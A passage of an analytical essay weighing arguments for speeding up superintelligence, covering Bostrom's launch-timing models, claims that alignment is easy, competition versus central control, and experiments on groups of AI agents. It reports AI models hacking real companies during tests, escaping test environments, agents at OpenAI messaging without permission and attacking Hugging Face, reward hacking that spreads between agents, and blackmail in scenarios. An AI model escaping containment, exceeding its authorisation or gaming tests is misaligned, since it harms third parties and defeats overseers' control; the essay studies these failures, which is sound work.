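In his models, launching can still be the best choice when the risk is enormous. One version assumes people are typically cautious with their own lives, so they would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying. If P(doom) starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan in that version is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

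### The opposite conclusion in 2003

Bostrom is an unexpected source for this argument, because he once made the best-known case for putting safety ahead of speed. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though each second of delay in settling other galaxies would prevent a huge number of possible lives.

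Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of it, while an added percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation, or 10 million times as much.

Both papers weigh the losses from a delay against the safety gained, but they reach opposite conclusions because one counts people alive today and the other counts all possible future people. Each year 0.75% of people alive today die, so a year's delay loses 0.75% of everything that group stands to gain. For all possible future people, the loss is close to zero. At a P(doom) of 10%, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile on the first view, and by roughly a ten-millionth of a point on the second.

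Few people hold either view in its pure form. The person-affecting view, like Torres's equivalence view, implies that universal infertility wouldn't be bad in itself if nobody suffered from it. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, so a view that counts only existing people describes their behaviour better than one that counts everybody equally. Both are right, because people care about the future of humanity, but not nearly as much as the 2003 calculation would require.

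Even a little concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a P(doom) of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves.

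Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he wanted to work out the consequences of one part of a more plausible ethics. The delays in his table are therefore best understood as the right ones for somebody who doesn't care at all whether humanity continues after them. Anyone who does care should wait longer, if waiting makes extinction less likely.

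### Consent

A heart patient can choose whether to have an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including children and people who would have refused. Bostrom replies that his calculations could inform the decision whoever makes it, and that the people who end up making it probably won't have a perfect right to. One could add that people who die during a delay never agreed to the delay.

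That last point has some force, particularly for someone with a terminal illness. But a delay leaves people with roughly the chances they already had, whereas a failed launch could take 60 years from a healthy child. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since protecting grandchildren is a reason to wait and saving grandparents is a reason to hurry. By this reasoning, Häggström, who is 58, would gain more from haste than most people, but he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

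Some people don't want to live for centuries. Bostrom suspects they are thinking of old age as it is now, with its pain and loneliness, rather than centuries of good health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value their remaining time even when they are ill, but not that they would risk everyone else's life to get more of it.

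### Unequal benefits

Bostrom's averages assume that everyone gets the new medicine. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If 1% of people got it, the average would rise to 53.6 years, and launching now would be better than never launching if P(doom) were below about 25%. But the other 99% would risk their lives and gain nothing, so they would do better to refuse at any P(doom) above zero.

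Advocates can reply that new technologies usually start out expensive and become cheap, as mobile phones did, and that superintelligence would make nearly everything cheaper. Bostrom goes further, arguing that giving priority to the worst-off is a reason to launch superintelligence sooner, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. His argument holds only if they share in the gains, and he leaves most questions about who benefits out of the paper.

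Some outcomes could also be worse than death. A commenter feared that a small group might align superintelligence to itself and rule everyone else permanently. Another replied that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work better, which removes only one motive for cruelty. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes, and including them would make a hasty launch look worse.

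### Uncertain medical gains

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing, or how soon. Bostrom himself expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence might design better treatments and find quicker ways to test them, but some of these delays would probably remain.

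There may also be other ways to save the same people. An AI built only to discover drugs doesn't need to run a company or improve itself, so governments could slow the most general systems while medical AI went ahead. Commenters also suggested research on ageing and better ways to preserve brains for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in these areas would justify waiting longer. In one of his scenarios with a P(doom) of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years.

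But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, as one commenter complained, though he spends many pages on different rates of safety progress. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up to have their body frozen. That may justify a low estimate, but it doesn't justify giving none. An advocate whose main concern is the 170,000 deaths a day also has a strong reason to fund research on ageing directly, since any success would save lives without adding to the risk from AI.

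## The claim that alignment is easy or happens by default

Bostrom's results depend on how high P(doom) is and how fast safety research can lower it. Many advocates put P(doom) so low that waiting would gain very little. Some think developers can shape an AI's mind directly. Others think a machine has only the drives its engineers give it, or that problems will appear gradually enough for people to fix them. Some of these arguments conflict. One relies on the success of training language models, but Yann LeCun, who makes another, thinks such models are inherently hard to control.

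### Direct control through training

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued for easy alignment in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering", as Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a much more pessimistic researcher. Their argument has four steps:

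1. People can influence one another only from outside, through upbringing, teaching, rewards and laws. Nobody can adjust the connections in a child's brain.
2. Developers can read and change every parameter of an AI model, meaning the numbers that determine its behaviour. The standard training method, gradient descent, measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants and nudges all the parameters to shrink the gap.
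3. Developers can also copy a model, test it in thousands of situations and undo a change that went badly, all at low cost.
4. Most people grow up with decent values even though parents have only weak tools. Developers have much stronger ones, so they should do better.

If this is right, models will mostly behave as developers train them to. Belrose and Pope also expected training to break up any secret plot by a model, because the parts of the network that carried it could do something more useful. They counted jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, as a form of control because the user gets what he wants. That is true, but it is not reassuring if the user wants a weapon.

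The last step is the weakest, because developers can change every parameter without knowing what each one does. Gradient descent strengthens whatever earns a reward, which may not be what the developer intended. If a model is rewarded for passing a set of checks and finds a way to fake them, training reinforces the faking, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Training also does little to remove a harmful tendency that never shows up during training and barely reduces the model's performance.

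The comparison with children is also limited because most decent adults live among people about as powerful as themselves, who can resist or punish them. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a much more powerful mind would behave.

### Only the drives that engineers build in

LeCun starts from something like the orthogonality thesis, which his opponents use to argue that AI is dangerous. If intelligence can go with almost any goal, an intelligent system doesn't have to want power. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved in groups where rank helped them survive and reproduce. A machine has no such history, so they concluded that it would want to dominate only if somebody gave it that drive.

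LeCun proposes a design, "objective-driven AI", that is meant to keep engineers in charge of the drives. The system contains a world model, which predicts the outcome ŝ(a) of any plan a. It then picks the plan that minimises

T(ŝ(a)), subject to G(ŝ(a)) = 0 for every guardrail

Here T measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the task, and G measures how badly it violates a guardrail. The system can act only by carrying out a plan that passes this test. In August 2025 LeCun said the guardrails he would build in include empathy and submission to humans, along with simpler ones such as not running people over. He left Meta at the end of that year and founded AMI Labs to develop AI based on world models.

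LeCun's view implies that language models will stay unreliable, because they produce text piece by piece and no explicit objective limits what they do. Their failures in 2026 therefore don't count against the objective-driven design he proposes, and may support his criticism of language models. But nobody has built an objective-driven system that rivals the leading language models, so his claim that such a system would be safe remains untested.

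If Häggström is right about self-protection and resources, a planner will tend to seek both even though nobody gave it a drive for power. LeCun would answer that the guardrails rule out such harmful plans, but then safety depends entirely on the guardrails.

Each guardrail checks a prediction, so if the world model wrongly predicts that a plan will hurt nobody, the guardrail lets the plan through. A planner that searches through millions of plans is likely to find some where the prediction is wrong. Engineers would also have to turn "submission to humans" into something a computer can score. That requires deciding which humans the system should submit to and what it should do if they disagree, and these questions make up much of the alignment problem.

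### Gradual problems and untestable predictions

Matthew Barnett and the other co-founders of Mechanize don't rely on a new design. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central claim is that present training methods produce AIs with alien preferences, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for survival but left them with a love of ice cream.

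Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent changes the whole network, so it is closer to the way a brain learns. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", just as someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

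Barnett and colleagues then argue against the idea that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after, and say that any solution has to work the first time AI gains that ability. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They say AIs will pass through the same range, which will give people time to notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes.

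Even within a range, there will still be a first time that an AI could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody can rehearse that exact situation. Gradual progress helps a lot if an AI's behaviour just below that point predicts its behaviour above it, with the same faults appearing at both levels. It helps much less if an AI has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs people's permission, or if it moves through the range faster than developers can learn from their mistakes.

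Barnett and colleagues' best-known charge is that predictions of doom are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong. They argue that millions of people use AI every day and it rarely if ever plots to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's motives, because companies trained the model to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison the office.

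Safety-focused critics reply that they have made many predictions that could have failed, including that AI would become a general agent rather than remain a passive tool. They disagree with Barnett and colleagues mainly about how AI development will end, so earlier evidence can't easily favour either side. If one engineer expects a bridge to collapse under a 40-tonne lorry and another expects it to hold, watching cars cross tests neither prediction.

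This is a fair reply, but pessimists should still be able to say what early signs of misalignment they expect. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that cheated on coding tasks, flattered users excessively or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues object that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, not alien. Their objection challenges the description of AI as alien more than the worry that it is dangerous, since a human with superhuman power and selfish aims would be dangerous too.

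It can be reasonable to count a single bad result against a model while giving it almost no credit for a single good one. Suppose an aligned model behaves acceptably in 99% of test situations and a misaligned one in 95%. One good result then favours alignment by only 99 to 95, while one bad result favours misalignment by 5 to 1. But good results add up, and if the situations are independent, 100 in a row favour alignment by about 60 to 1.

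Barnett and colleagues are right that everyday experience counts as evidence, unless a misaligned model would behave as well as an aligned one in every ordinary situation. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory describes a model much like that, friendly in familiar conditions but dangerous once it has far more power. Evidence from unfamiliar conditions, some of which emerged in 2026, is therefore more useful than additional pleasant conversations.

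### Evidence that training works

From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions. Barnett and colleagues point out that the company achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without needing a grand solution to alignment.

Blackmail is a good test case, since it is on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Researchers at Anthropic found that leading models would sometimes blackmail people in invented scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other failures that the repair didn't cover, including agents that altered records or hid a change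 to computer code.

The best measurements come from an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026, after its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The company studied what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It gave one copy of a half-trained Claude Mythos 5 extra alignment training, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy with extra training averaged 2.8.

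Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, so the improvement apparently came from more general changes to training. Belrose and Pope would predict this, and it is better evidence for their view than a model passing a test that developers had trained it to pass.

Yet the same assessment shows that a company can have an alignment tool and not use it in the model it releases. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early forms of the alignment exercises and made one version of the model with them and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so the company released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". In this case the wish to please customers worked against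 alignment, though some advocates expect markets to reward well-aligned AI.

### The incidents of 2026

The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed happened during cybersecurity tests in which it asked Claude models to retrieve hidden data from a practice target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

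Anthropic's first explanation was similarly mild. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the models' attacks on real targets to their belief that everything was a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, had kept saying that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the proof was unmistakable.

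The other models behaved somewhat better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. In July this looked like a sign of progress. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that only the most recent model had stopped without prompting. The model usually continued in later reruns, which suggested that it had stopped partly by luck.

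Anthropic found no sign that the models in these four incidents worked together, hid what they had done or had any aim beyond their assigned task. This fits LeCun's claim that machines don't spontaneously acquire a desire to dominate. The incidents fit less well with the idea that machines do only what engineers intend. Mythos 5 went looking for money without being asked, because it needed a phone number to open an account.

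How often this happens depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six of those runs. When the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for similar tests, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

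In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes failures outside hacking tests. Claude submitted forms on real websites when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe, with minimal effects. In one case, a small model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this rarer.

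In the most serious case, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, driven mainly by an unreleased research model, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to a test. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared messages without permission and about 700 took part in the attack. Some noted in their written reasoning that the action was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway.

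OpenAI first regarded the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the intrusion: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

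Elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and training then reinforced it. This is the most awkward finding for Belrose and Pope. Anthropic found something similar when it built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models attacked, but a version deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. Both results support the claim that AIs learn what developers train them to do, but they also show that developers can train a model to do something without meaning to.

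### Corrected errors or growing failures

An advocate can read all this as ordinary engineering. Nobody died, and the companies found the faults, told those affected, published what went wrong and changed their methods. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its response, including monitors that halt a test when a model tries to leave its isolated environment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the break-ins mainly as failures of containment that well-known security practices can address. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible risks before any of this happened.

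Critics think reward hacking does more damage as models become more capable. In 2025 the typical example was a model cheating on a coding exercise, but a year later it was hundreds of agents breaking into another company. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic" when it isn't. OpenAI says that reward hacks have grown more complex as its models have become more capable, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

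"Caught and corrected" also overstates how quickly developers noticed these failures. Iteration works only if they notice a failure while they can still do something about it. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the company didn't uncover the full extent until after an alert on 19 July. Anthropic found one of its four incidents about seven months after it happened. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

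Anthropic's own tests give each side something to point to. The table shows how often its models misbehaved in two simulated settings, with older models roughly first:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
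| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts have clearly become rarer. Harmful actions in the hacking exercise fell sharply after Mythos 5, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took them more often than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the models' exact order, because the results depend on how its automated tester sets up each situation. A more serious problem is that the newer models took harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so nobody can be sure how they would have acted if it had been real.

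Both readings could be correct, because danger depends on how often failures happen and how much harm each one does. If each generation of models fails half as often but can do ten times as much damage, expected harm grows fivefold per generation, and 125-fold over three. An advocate who cites falling failure rates therefore needs to show that those rates are falling faster than the potential damage is rising.

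To tell the readings apart, independent testers could write new tests after each model's training, using situations the model couldn't distinguish from actual use. They would record how often the model did serious harm, how bad the harm could have been and how long the developer's monitors took to notice. If more capable models did less harm in total on these tests, and the results predicted how models behaved after release, the advocates' account would look right. The critics' account would look right if models improved only on known problems while new problems grew more severe or took longer to find.

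Even a good record wouldn't prove that the first AI able to overpower humanity would choose not to. It would give people a reason to trust the tests when that AI was nearly ready, but after the summer of 2026 they don't yet have that reason.

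## The claim that competition protects people better than central control

Some advocates accept that individual AIs will misbehave but expect people to be safe as long as there are many AIs and nobody controls the only powerful one. They fear a monopoly on AI more than AI itself, as Verdon told Manifold in July 2026. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen asks governments to let open-source AI spread freely and compete with the big companies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, wrote later that year that open source was the only way to keep software safe and free from monopoly.

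Their argument has five steps:

1. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Powerful AI could do all of their jobs, so a company or government with the only such AI could dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently.
2. Nobody deserves that much trust.
3. If many companies and countries have AIs of similar strength, the others can resist any one that attacks or cheats.
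4. Customers abandon products that harm them, so companies that want to make money have to build safe AI.
5. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the power to defend themselves to people who can't afford the big companies' AI or don't trust it.

If this claim is right, laws that restrict who may build AI make people less safe, because fewer developers control AI as a result. Alignment also becomes a smaller problem, because each developer has to make its AI serve its own customers, and competition limits the damage when one fails to do so.

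In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord defend the second step by arguing that a hierarchy fails if somebody corrupts the people at the top, and that information gets less accurate on its way up to them. Most safety-focused critics would agree that a monopoly on superintelligence is dangerous, but they doubt that rivals, customers and open models would protect people.

### Rivals, customers and open models

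Rivals can keep an attacker in check only if defending is about as easy as attacking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that defending is harder in biology. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its discovery, long before an updated vaccine was ready. The paper adds that when many groups have a dangerous technology, the least cautious group may decide what happens.

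If each group with a powerful model had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one group would do so in a given year would be about 5% with five groups and 63% with 100. Spreading powerful AI among more groups therefore makes this kind of catastrophe more likely, unless the groups also prevent some. But it makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, because a dictator needs a monopoly.

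Customers do abandon products that harm them, and a coding assistant that deletes its users' files will soon lose users. They have less reason to abandon a product that harms somebody else, just as drivers kept buying cars whose fumes made other people ill. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company. Customers may also fail to notice a fault, or prefer a product that has it.

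Casado's argument works well for ordinary software, because anyone can read open code, find a flaw and publish a fix. Open-weight models have some of the same advantages. Independent researchers can study them, and no company can cut off the people who use them. But nobody can read billions of parameters as a programmer reads code, and users can remove a model's safety training with a little extra training. The developer also can't recall a released model, so if it turns out to help people make pathogens, an attacker can keep the old copy.

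### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin also fears monopoly, but he takes the risk of extinction seriously. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, warned that a superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars. Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, describes his proposal, d/acc, as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up four kinds of defence:

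- Physical defence, such as energy and communications that keep working when a central network fails.
- Biological defence, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines.
- Cyber defence, such as provably secure software, and cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing others.
- Information defence, such as tools that help people with opposing views agree on corrections to misleading posts.

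BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* reports that Vitalik Buterin would slow down riskier technologies, warns against totalitarian surveillance, and prefers AI that works with people over AI that acts alone.

Buterin disagrees with e/acc about whether the market will produce the right technologies. Verdon and Bayeslord trust it to find the best use for each invention, but Buterin thinks people have to choose a direction deliberately because maximising profit won't lead them to the right one. For example, clean indoor air protects everyone in a building, including those who didn't pay for it, so companies have too little reason to provide it.

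He is also less confident that rival AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers work hard to stop any one program or group from dominating the network, and this experience makes him worry that a balance of power between superintelligences would be unstable. He hopes that in the long run people might keep up by merging with AI, which would transform humanity rather than replace it.

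Buterin is willing to consider delay as well. In 2023 he asked people on three platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to use freely, they would rather give one party a monopoly on it or delay it by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. His followers aren't typical of the public, but they chose an option that the argument for competition leaves out. Someone who fears a monopoly on AI can ask for slower development as well as for more companies building it.

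One difficulty with d/acc is that the same technology can often be used for both attack and defense. Hendrycks and colleagues describe researchers who took an AI built to design non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Another difficulty, raised in *reply to vitalik on d acc*, is that d/acc works only if people choose to build the right things and approve of others who do, perhaps for centuries.

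Buterin's January 2025 update relies less on goodwill. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he proposed legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers, which would give them a reason to care about harm to people who aren't customers. He also proposed a "soft pause", built into industrial hardware, that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He would support the pause only if he became convinced that liability was not enough.

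In his design, large AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the signers couldn't disable rivals' chips while sparing their allies'. At 10% of the original computing power, a training run that now takes three months would take two and a half years, and at 1% it would take 25 years.

This is a form of central control and the clearest break with e/acc. The all-or-nothing rule makes the power harder to abuse, but a body that could stop nearly all the world's AI could still demand a great deal by threatening to do so.

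### Selection among AIs

Competition also affects which kinds of AI become common. Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AIs because they differ from one another, new versions inherit much from older ones, and people copy some versions more than others. Traits that help an AI spread will therefore become more common, even if nobody wants them.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition may favour selfish traits in AIs, and that AIs could eventually displace humanity. An AI is selfish in this sense if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, even if it doesn't care about itself. For example, an AI that hides its mistakes or makes itself hard to replace might win more customers than an honest one. Even a small advantage could make such AIs the majority. If 1% of AIs hide their mistakes, and companies copy them 10% more often than the others in each round, they will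 be in the majority after 49 rounds.

Advocates can reply that people do the selecting. Breeders made dogs friendly by keeping the friendliest ones, and companies that want obedient AI will choose obedient AI. This reply is good for traits that buyers can see, but weaker for faults they can't detect, and it fails if AIs start choosing which other AIs to use. A monopoly would still involve selection, because a single developer also keeps the versions that seem to work best.

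### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could lose power even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
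3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AIs may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People may eventually be unable to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

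This can happen without any AI rebelling, and competition speeds it up. If AI makes better and faster decisions than managers, a company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't.

Replacing workers with AI would undermine the idea that customers will keep AI safe, because most customers have money to spend only as long as somebody needs their work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments also had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

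People might not notice the loss at first, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while wages fell from 60% of it to 10%, workers would still earn two thirds more. But they could become poor later if AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because with mass unemployment many companies would lose their customers and voters would have a strong reason to intervene while they still could. Governments could also tax AI companies and distribute the money.

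Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution or owning shares might keep people well off for a time, but they think people's influence would still shrink. Politicians eagerly court pensioners even though pensioners don't work, but they do so in countries that still depend on other people's work. Nobody knows how governments would treat a whole population they didn't need.

If the argument is right, aligning each AI with its user is not enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

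### Experiments with groups of AIs

In autumn 2026, researchers published three studies of how AI agents behave in groups. The studies are relevant to the hope that AIs will keep one another in check.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each recorded in advance. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were told not to tailor their code to the test, and to report it if they couldn't complete the task as specified. When working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

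Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most before anyone had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

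About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the main figures mostly describe that model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This supports the advocates' case for variety, because a market with several kinds of AI may include some that don't copy cheats. Claude models don't reliably avoid it, though. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The cheating also didn't always last, since none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

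*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but catching 95% would cost at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

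With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

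The main problem in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any agent's code.

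The agents in both studies were teammates, whereas companies in a market have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that served different users. It compared one agent per user with one agent for everyone in 77 scenarios where users shared something limited, such as a computing budget. The table gives results for two models when separate agents could message one another. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

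| Shared resource | Model | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for a software release | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Queue for a software release | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 71% | 84% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% |

In the remaining setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

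Separate agents failed in different ways. In the larger groups that shared a computing budget, many agents never acted. OpenAI's and Qwen's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Separate agents with clearer rules sometimes did better than a central planner. In the clinic, the researchers told separate Opus 5 agents not to turn urgent patients away with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The agents' success rate rose to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions.

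### From simulated groups to real markets

None of these experiments tested a real market. Paliskara and colleagues didn't give their agents prices or enforceable property rights. With these, a researcher with an urgent job could have bought computing time from one who could wait, and nobody could have lawfully stopped another user's job. Economists have long known that people who share a resource without rules tend to waste it. Vaid's agents gained nothing by exposing a cheat, whereas a company that exposes a competitor's cheating may win that competitor's customers.

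Real markets can still go wrong in similar ways. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks copied one another's investments in risky mortgages that rating agencies had approved. Competing AI companies may copy one another's methods, or assume that somebody else has checked a shared tool. The experiments give good reason to doubt that AIs will police one another automatically, but they are only weak evidence that no market could make them do so.

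The remedies also don't require a monopoly on AI, though both need someone with authority. Srinivasan and colleagues put one agent in charge of safety within a team, and thousands of competing companies could do the same. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

### When the centre fails

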